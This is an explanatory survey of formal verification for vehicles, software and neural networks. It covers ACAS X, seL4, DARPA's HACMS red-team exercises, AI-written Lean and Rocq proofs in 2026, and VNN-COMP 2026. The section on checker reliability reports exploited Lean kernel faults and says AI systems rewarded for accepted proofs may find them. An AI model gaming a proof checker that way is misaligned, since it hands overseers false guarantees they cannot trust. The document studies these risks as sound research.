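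The table in the 2015 version of ACAS X had two parts, one with about 700,000 grid points and the other with 38 million, so verifying it directly was impractical. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead began by using physics to work out, for each piece of advice, where the other aircraft could be without any risk of a near collision. ACAS X defines a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

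Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 knots, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds immediately, accelerating at a quarter of g, the aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. By then the gap has closed by about 1.5 nautical miles. Allowing for the 500 feet of horizontal separation, the advice is safe only if the aircraft start at least 1.6 nautical miles apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, flying level until then, they must start about 3 nautical miles apart. The full model also allows for a pilot who moves the wrong way during the delay.

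Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera to prove that no near collision occurs if the system gives only advice that is safe in this sense and the pilot follows it. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the intruder kept a constant speed and direction, and that the pilot's own aircraft did not turn. They considered the result useful because most aircraft fly straight most of the time. They also proved that their definition of a safe region, which referred to every future moment, was equivalent to a set of explicit formulas. A computer could evaluate these formulas quickly enough to compare the regions with the table.

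The comparison showed that parts of the table were provably safe. Elsewhere it found situations in which following the advice could lead to a near collision, and the researchers reported these to the developers. The conflicts were of several kinds, and not all were mistakes:

- The system might give weak advice now and strengthen or reverse it later. The 2015 analysis rejected any advice that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if the system would have corrected it in time.
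- Pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often, so the designers had accepted some risk in exchange for fewer alerts.
- Some advice was simply unexpected. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the proof to advice that the system can correct later, which removed an important source of false alarms. They still found conflicts, and reported that the extension had exposed "very relevant unexpected behaviors".

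Even where the table agreed with the theorem, the guarantee was incomplete. The 2015 comparison checked only grid points, whereas the aircraft uses values interpolated between them. It also left out the adjustments the system makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground.

Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues later independently evaluated the final version of ACAS X with a formally verified test, in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) then treated the encounter as a game, so the analysis no longer assumed that the other aircraft would fly as predicted.

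### Can anyone model an open environment?

All these proofs depend on a model, and one objection is that nobody can model a busy street. Muehlhauser put a version of this objection to Platzer in 2014, quoting a 1999 article by Levitt. Levitt argued that robots in open environments would meet objects and events that nobody had modelled, so they would need to use decision theory, choosing actions by weighing the value of their possible outcomes.

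Platzer replied that decision theory needs even more models. The designer has to specify what the robot believes at the start, how its observations change those beliefs, and what each action costs. He said it was inconclusive to argue that "the cure to using models is to use more models". ACAS X illustrates his point, since its designers used decision theory and still had to assume how pilots and intruders behave. Platzer had seen one interim version that was optimal by its own criteria but "just not what anybody would want".

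He also rejected Levitt's view that perfect perception would leave almost no uncertainty about a robot's behaviour. The surgical robot's faults did not come from poor sensors, since its controller could have pushed the tool through a wall even with exact data on the tool's position.

This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks decision theory avoids the need for models, but it doesn't show that the models used in proofs are good enough. A controller based on slightly wrong probabilities may still make mostly sensible choices, whereas a theorem guarantees nothing once one of its assumptions is false. Adding a disturbance u helps with braking and wind, where the error is a number with a plausible limit, but it is harder to set a limit on everything that might appear in a street.

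Platzer's better evidence is that writing a model can expose assumptions nobody knew they had made. When members of his group tried the verified controller for their ground robot, they were frustrated that it avoided narrow doorways. It did so because something might rush out from behind the door frame, where the robot could not see it. This caution followed from allowing obstacles to move anywhere, though nobody had programmed it.

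A separate, unverified controller treated walls as fixed and sometimes collided. Its developers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles caused problems in practice. In effect, the controller had to treat a corner as if it could move. The group's industrial partners told Platzer that the verified controller was not too cautious for its intended use. This is Platzer's account of his own tool, but the error is easy to understand, and the proof gave a specific reason to look for it.

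Proving that a model is safe does not show that the model matches reality. In his 2019 overview, Platzer imagined someone taking a verified model of a bouncing ball and renaming the file "car". The prover would still accept it, but no car would be safer. The model was inaccurate even for balls, because he had simplified it by assuming that they bounce back to their full height forever. He proposed generating monitors that check during operation whether reality still fits the model.

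### The tool in 2026

The effort this work required was a problem from the start. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, a page about a $200,000 grant for faster verification, acknowledges that the ACAS X analysis took "non-negligible effort". That much effort was reasonable for a system that might fly all over the world, but few products could justify it. The grant supported the first public release of KeYmaera X's source code and tools for automating common proof steps.

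Changing a design creates further work, because engineers have to prove it safe again. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) addresses this with a logic that can also state how two programs are related. A program α refines a program β, written α ≤ β, if β can reach every state that α can reach. If β is safe, α must be safe too. For example, engineers could replace the car's free choice with a rule that it always brakes within 60 metres of the light. The old program could already do everything the new one can, so the old proof still applies. A change that lets the car reach new states, such as fitting weaker brakes, still needs a new argument.

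Seemingly harmless changes to a model can undermine a proof about it. Prebet and Platzer consider adding a test that a new variable n is 0, followed by an instruction that sets n to 1. Even if no other part of the program uses n, the test fails on the second pass through a loop and the run ends. A model of a car altered this way would cover only the first control interval, so a proof about it would be easy and almost worthless. Prebet and Platzer give formal conditions for making such changes safely and show how to automate some of the proofs. The trusted core of KeYmaera X now supports the logic.

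Interviewed by Kamburjan (2023) for *On The Relationship of AI And Programs*, Platzer proposed using learned components for good performance and symbolic methods for safety. At the stoplight, a neural network could decide when to accelerate, but only if the proved test showed there was room. The network would not need its own proof, but the test would still need correct figures for distance, speed and braking.

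The grade for proving that a vehicle's motion is safe is *demonstrated*. ACAS X comes closest to *in use*, because researchers applied the method to successive versions of a real system during its development, including the final one. But the proofs only evaluated the system's advice. In the versions the researchers examined, a pilot would hear whatever the optimised table recommended, whether or not it fell within a proved region. The train and surgical-robot proofs were about designs, and no railway or hospital is known to depend on them. Platzer mentioned industrial partners in car making and robotics, and the grade would rise if one of them relied on such a proof in a product.

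## Proving that the software has no exploitable errors

The proofs about cars, trains and aircraft assumed that the software would behave as its model did. A programming mistake can make that false. Suppose the electronic door lock stores the digits someone types in eight slots of memory, and the next slot records whether the door is locked. If the program doesn't count the digits, a ninth one lands in that slot and may unlock the door. The model doesn't include this transition because the designer never intended it.

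This mistake is a buffer overflow, and attackers have long used such errors to take over computers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a song that the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage prepared in 2011. It played perfectly on a PC, but on one car's CD player it overflowed a buffer and let them run their own code. They could then replace the software throughout the car, including the part that controls the brakes.

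The fifth promise of the 2010s was to prove that a vehicle's code contains no exploitable errors. This is narrower than a promise that the vehicle will not hit anyone, and much easier to state. For example, "the program never writes outside the memory set aside for it" means the same thing in a door lock and in a helicopter, and proving it does not require a model of the street.

### What the seL4 proof states

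seL4, the verified kernel that Gerwin Klein described to MIRI, made the promise look realistic. It is a microkernel, the part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. It gives each program its own memory, passes messages between programs and tracks what each one may access. An error in the kernel can expose every program running on it.

The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in every situation, then proved that the C code refines it, in the sense used for Platzer's car programs. The proof rules out buffer overflows, crashes and the use of memory that the kernel has already released. Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces its access rules and that engineers can configure it to keep two groups of programs from affecting each other.

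*seL4*, the team's 2010 account, lists what the original proof assumed to be correct: the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware, and the code that starts the kernel. The assumption about the compiler left a serious gap, because a processor runs the compiler's output, not the C code. The team later closed this gap by proving that the compiled program behaves as the C code does. According to the blog microkerneldude, this also removed the subtler risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers had understood the rules of C differently. The proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly. The seL4 project still tests the kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of its code is correct.

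CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, shows why such assumptions deserve attention. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs he had found by feeding randomly generated programs to various compilers. A few were in CompCert, all in its unverified front end or its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, he found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, where every other compiler he tested had some.

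Proof of this quality required a great deal of work. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of seL4's C code. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine more improving the tools. If effort grew only in proportion to size, proving a million lines of code would take 1,100 person-years. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide below 5,000.

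Fisher and colleagues drew practical lessons from seL4 and seven other verified systems. They advised engineers to verify only the parts that security depends on, and to write the code and its proof together because existing code is harder to verify.

### A drone and a helicopter under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme applied this advice to vehicles and had professional hackers attack them. Kathleen Fisher, who is not the Fisher of the Liverpool group, ran the programme for a time. The researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter that used open-source software, then moved on to using the same methods on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

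The attackers, known as the Red Team, had six weeks for each assessment and access to all the documentation and source code. They also took part in design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The programme excluded physical attacks and concentrated on remote ones because an attacker can aim them at many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware was correct.

At the start, the Red Team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune, but DARPA's *HACMS* records that the Red Team quickly reached its flight-control computer.

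The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a deliberately limited language whose compiler produces C code without memory errors. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- No part of the new software makes a memory error.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any well-formed message with valid credentials that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller, which acts on it.

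After another six weeks, the Red Team had not found a way in. The new version lacked a little of the original's functionality, such as part of its satellite navigation.

Few manufacturers can afford to rewrite most of a vehicle's software, so the second phase tested whether verified code could protect itself from unverified code. The quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held Linux and a camera program. By the end of the programme, the researchers had treated the parts of their vehicles in different ways:

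| Part | Treatment |
|---|---|
| seL4 | Already proved correct and able to keep partitions separate |
| Quadcopter flight control and radio messages | Rewritten in restricted languages, with the three properties above proved |
| Helicopter geofence, which keeps it inside a set area | Proved to match its specification |
| Linux and the camera program | Unverified, and confined to their own partition |
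| Processors and other hardware | Assumed correct |

This time the researchers gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so the attackers could run any code there. After six weeks they could not break out of it or disturb the flight of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying. DARPA also let them attack the Little Bird in flight with two test pilots on board. The attack failed, and the pilots noticed nothing unusual in the helicopter's performance.

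The before-and-after comparison slightly overstates what proof contributed. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers also gave it authentication, a better processor and a new operating system, so ordinary good engineering might have stopped the first attack. The test with administrator rights is stronger evidence, because the attackers were already inside the computer and seL4 separated them from the flight controls. Their failure is also evidence that the real hardware behaved well enough for the theorem to apply, which the proof had to assume. DARPA says nobody has broken into the system since, including during a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON.

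### A secure helicopter can still crash

HACMS did not prove that either vehicle flies safely or makes good decisions. The third property guarantees that a valid order gets through, even if it sends the quadcopter into a hillside or comes from an attacker who has stolen the operator's credentials. A program without memory errors can still miscalculate the vehicle's altitude. The geofence comes closest to a guarantee about flight, but it does not stop the helicopter from hitting obstacles inside the permitted area.

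To prove more, engineers would need a model of the vehicle's motion like Platzer's, or a check of its decisions like the Liverpool group's. Those proofs depend on this one, because a verified braking rule is useless if someone can overwrite it by radio.

In the final phase, the researchers studied how to transfer the work to small ground robots, military trucks, ship control systems and satellites. DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and the British research agency ARIA later decided to build on HACMS. In a keynote, Fisher (2025) lists successor programmes at DARPA, including one to replace old code with verified code piece by piece and another to make formal tools usable by ordinary developers.

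### How AI cut the cost

Cost remained the main obstacle to proving that ordinary software has no exploitable errors. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to remove this obstacle. He argued that their tendency to make things up does no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. Schumann had made the same point about proof search in 2014.

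In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem, which the company's language model Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. At that rate, Claude would take about ten hours to write as many lines as the seL4 proof contains.

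Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, though. According to figures that Fisher and colleagues collected, CompCert's developer needed three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof, while the seL4 team produced nearly three times as many lines per person-year.

The most direct evidence about software is a study that Anthropic carried out with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing (running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes). Their developers had written them without proof in mind, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against trying to verify such code nine years earlier.

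The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes each input to the library. The specification required this program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude proved the property for 239 entry points.

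OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reported that the proofs came to about 180 million lines in Rocq, another proof checker. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

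EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of these guarantees. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points, so a program that calls the same library in another way may still trigger an error. They also hold only within a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design. The same library compiled for an ordinary laptop is a different sequence of instructions and needs its own proof. A program can also satisfy the specification by exiting normally with the wrong answer, as an XML reader would if it returned a blank document for every file.

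Others are already working on the processor gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete compiled Linux program for x86, the processor design used in most PCs. Frontier AI models did part of the work under expert guidance. Leip believed it was the first published proof of its kind, and acknowledged that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

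AI is also being used to verify vehicle software. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) let AI agents study three existing programs, decide what to prove about them, and prove it, with almost no human involvement. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. If such work becomes routine, engineers could verify much of the software that HACMS had to leave in the Linux partition. But when the agents also choose what to prove, the number of theorems does not show how much of the autopilot is correct.

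The software that AI runs on is another candidate for proof. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure". The research institute RAND has funded a practical test of AI-assisted proof. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that sets up encrypted connections, in far less time than a manual proof would take. That is about an eighth the size of seL4, but the code is already deployed and its developers did not write it to be verified.

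### Does the statement say what was meant?

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but recent mathematics supports their argument.

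The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a careless translation of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the translation asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An error that makes the statement false is fairly harmless, because a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Stating something true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the proof will then succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written with AI, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the Xena Project found that the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed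 the checker could easily have assumed so.

Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, now has a machine-checked version whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. The problem was much smaller for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement was already in Lean's mathematical library, which human experts maintain, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved that statement.

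Software seldom comes with an existing, trusted statement of what should be proved. Fisher and colleagues thought that the seL4 kernel had taken more effort to verify than the CompCert compiler partly because nobody can write down concisely what a correct kernel does, whereas a correct compiler only has to preserve the meaning of the program. "Does not crash" is an even shorter specification, which helps to explain how one study could cover 239 entry points. Nobody has a comparably short specification for driving well.

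### Can the checker be wrong?

Kleppmann had thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. Less than eight months later, on July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. According to the conjecture, if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof worked by exploiting a fault in Lean's kernel, the small program on which the whole system depends, not by finding an exception to the conjecture.

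Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false". In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so an attacker could have used the fault to "prove" that a program has no memory errors. According to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report and released it the same day.

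One safeguard is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Slides from Lean (2026) list several such checkers. But Openwall (2026) reported that the false disproof also passed one of them, nanoda. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda had a different fault, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker is therefore weaker protection against an adversary than against an honest mistake, although each further checker still adds an obstacle.

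Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such faults. In September the security company Trail of Bits found another, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's logical definition of one text operation gave an empty result where the compiled code returned the whole text. Using both, the company could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A human mathematician has little reason to look for such faults, but an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find them without anyone intending it.

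These faults do not undermine the October study, which used Rocq, and do not show that most Lean proofs are wrong. Developers can correct a checker and run the old proofs again, which is much easier than finding a wrong assumption about a road. The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. The blog kirancodes.me describes a data-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. Testing exposed a fault in the unverified software that Lean programs need in order to run.

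Proving that code is free of particular classes of error is *in use*, the highest grade so far. Airbus's analysis of its flight software already qualified for that grade in 2014. Fisher and colleagues also describe Infer, a tool that Facebook ran on every change to its apps to rule out two common kinds of error. Protecting a whole vehicle in this way is *demonstrated*. DARPA reports that the HACMS tools have moved into government and industry, but it names no vehicle in regular service that depends on the proofs. AI-written proofs about existing libraries are also *demonstrated*. According to its original summary, HACMS was to prove safety as well as security. If that meant safe flight, the proof of safety is *not delivered*, apart from the geofence.

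## Verifying neural networks and other learned components

A neural network can run without memory errors and still mistake a child for a traffic cone. Its code is short and ordinary, but its answers depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network does well on examples. The sixth promise of the 2010s was to extend proof to such learned components. Engineers often could not specify what they wanted to prove, and when they could, the computation took too long. Since 2017 the computation has become far faster, but the specifications are almost as hard to write as before.

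### No formula for a pedestrian

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car's camera network recognises pedestrians. A first attempt at the specification might be:

□ (pedestrianAhead → output = pedestrian)

The right side is easy, because the network's output is a label that a program can read. The left side is about the street, while the network receives only a grid of brightness values. The engineer therefore has to replace *pedestrianAhead* with a condition on those values that is true of every image that contains a pedestrian, whether the pedestrian is in a wheelchair, in a carnival costume or half hidden by a van. Nobody knows how to write that condition, and if someone did, the car could use it instead of the network.

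The engineer could instead require the right answer on every photograph in a labelled collection, but running the network on the collection would check this without a proof, and the result would not cover photographs not yet taken. If a second network defined what counts as a pedestrian, the proof would show only that the two networks agree.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out the wider problem. Learning makes it harder to model the system, to model its environment and to write the specification, and they added two further challenges, concerning computation and design:

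| Challenge | Why learning makes it harder | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nobody can list every relevant variable in rush-hour traffic, and a model that allows everything produces too many false alarms | Find assumptions that are enough for safety, and monitor them on the road |
| Specification | Nobody has an exact statement of what an object recogniser should do | Specify the whole vehicle instead |
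| Learned system | A trained network is hard to simplify, and it may change as new data arrive | Build simpler abstractions of the network, and have it explain its predictions |
| Computation | Most tools answer yes or no, but these systems also raise questions of degree and probability | Develop randomised and quantitative methods |
| Design method | No theory covers how to combine learned and conventional parts | Use the specification during training, and combine proof with checks in operation |

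They thought that a formal specification of a learned component might be impossible to write but might also be unnecessary. Their advice was, in effect, to specify the behavior of the whole system instead. An engineer can require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object without mentioning the network, and that requirement is about as easy to state as Platzer's rule for the stoplight.

This does make the specification easier, but the proof still has to connect pixels with objects. The engineer now needs a model of which images the camera may deliver when an object is ten metres away. That is nearly as hard to write as a definition of a pedestrian, so much of the difficulty has moved from the specification into the model of the environment. (Engineers can also leave the network unproved and put a monitor around it.)

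### Why each unit doubles the work

Some networks do have specifications that people can write, and for these the obstacle was computation. A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up numbers from the previous layer, multiplying each by a parameter, and then applies a simple function to the total. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

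ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Without ReLUs, the whole network would be linear, and computers solve linear problems quickly even with thousands of variables. Each ReLU gives a verifier two linear cases to consider, depending on whether the input is positive or negative. Every additional unit can double the number of cases, so n units can produce 2ⁿ. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ potential cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

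Interval arithmetic needs less computation because it avoids splitting and tracks only the range of each value. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does ReLU(x). However, the ranges don't include how values depend on each other. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, which gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. This over-approximation is sound but too loose to prove that the difference stays below 0.5. In a deep network, the looseness tends to grow from layer to layer.

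Modern tools reduce the loss by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the inputs, which preserve some of the relationships between values. When the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases, a combination called branch and bound. Suppose a tool must prove that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. With interval bounds, each term can reach 1, so the sum might be 2. The tool then splits on the sign of x, which settles both units at once. The second term is 0 if x is positive and the first is 0 if x is negative, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases.

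### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early result concerned ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system that Jeannin and colleagues had studied. ACAS Xu chose its advice from a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Earlier tests of the system had simulated 1.5 million encounters but still left gaps between the tested points.

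In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units (ReLUs) in six layers, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the network advises the option with the lowest score.

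Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and searches for an input that violates the property. During the search it lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it several times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined which case applied to each of the rest. Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within four hours.

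The researchers then tried ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time for the answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
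| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is now "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

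They also proved three more properties of single networks, the slowest of which took 50 hours.

The two properties failed for different reasons. The failure after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between a network and the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so they may favor a turn even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong there, even though it covered networks with only five inputs, all of them quantities an engineer understands.

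The proofs also cover less than the earlier work on ACAS X. They establish what advice a network gives in a certain region but leave out the aircraft's motion, so they do not show that following the advice prevents a collision.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on that input. But no known algorithm can always find a violation or rule one out in polynomial time, and such an algorithm exists only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The theorem concerns worst cases, so tools may still be fast on many practical networks.

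### What local robustness proves

For networks that classify images, researchers mostly turned to a property that avoids defining the objects. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate:

(|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i) → label(x′) = label(x)

The engineer picks a photograph, and the verifier proves that no small change to its pixels will change the network's label. This matters because attackers can often make a network mislabel an image with changes too small for people to see.

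One such proof can cover an enormous number of images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step out of 255, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with 1,466 digits. But they all look the same to a person. If a pedestrian in the image moves one pace to the left, many pixels change by far more than one brightness step, and the proof no longer applies.

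Local robustness does not require the label to be right. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a mailbox can still be robust if it gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered version of the image. A network that labels every image "empty road" is robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way when the image is altered within a set limit.

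Certified accuracy is still low. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report figures for some of the best networks trained to be provably robust, tested on images from ten everyday categories. When each brightness value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, a standard-width network was right on 84% of the images and certified on 66%. When the limit was 8 steps, a network trained for that limit was right on 57% and certified on 35%. A car could not rely on a network that misclassifies more than four images in ten, however robust its other answers are.

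Some of the certified distances are tiny. In one benchmark, an indoor robot has to recognise objects while its camera moves, and the permitted movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Such results show that the mathematics can handle camera motion, but robots move much further.

Reluplex could already prove local robustness in 2017, but the time it needed rose steeply with δ, the distance from the input that the proof covered. For one input its developers tried, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. They also defined a global version, which requires similar outputs for every pair of similar inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

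### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. In July 2026, thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved that the network satisfies the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample showing that the network violates it in the other 1,182.

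These are some of the best results:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Questions solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying small images in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Classifying small images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
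| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

In 2017, Reluplex took days to answer some of the ACAS Xu questions and left others unanswered. In 2026, three tools answered every one within a time limit of just under two minutes. Seshia and colleagues had considered a network with "thousands of parameters" already challenging to model, and VGGNet-16 has 138 million.

However, the participants chose the questions, so the overall 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on networks in general. Some questions were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered as a baseline, solved 46%. Other questions were hard by design. One set included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and the best result on that set was 38 out of 60.

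The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the questions about VGGNet-16 allow only one pixel to change, which can leave most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive. A small network is harder to verify if many of its ReLUs could be in either state. For one set of questions, the designers rewrote networks to compute exactly the same function with more of these undetermined ReLUs, which made the networks harder to verify.

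Two of the rows show what a solved question may mean. For traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of these networks robust. The sentence classifiers screen messages to chatbots, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model, which the proof did not cover, first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies them. The property is that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in a box around the paraphrases of one sentence. The property failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence.

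AI has begun to reduce the labour here too. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108 questions, and the organisers marked none of its answers incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Can the verifier be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that none exists is harder to check because the competition does not require tools to output a proof that a small, separate program could inspect. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, users have to trust the whole verifier, whereas seL4's proof depends on a small checker.

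In a test on vision transformers, a type of image network related to language models, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have had a better method, but a faulty tool that always answered "robust" would also have scored 200, because the test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. They warned that the test may not reveal unsound tools.

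Another source of error is rounding. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, because the format has no room for the last digit. So (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different totals, which may change the network's output label if two labels have almost equal scores.

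Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and restarted part of the calculation if the accumulated error exceeded one millionth, but its developers acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Three years later, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors could be exploited. They efficiently found inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims about an existing network, and they built networks that led another verifier to a wrong result.

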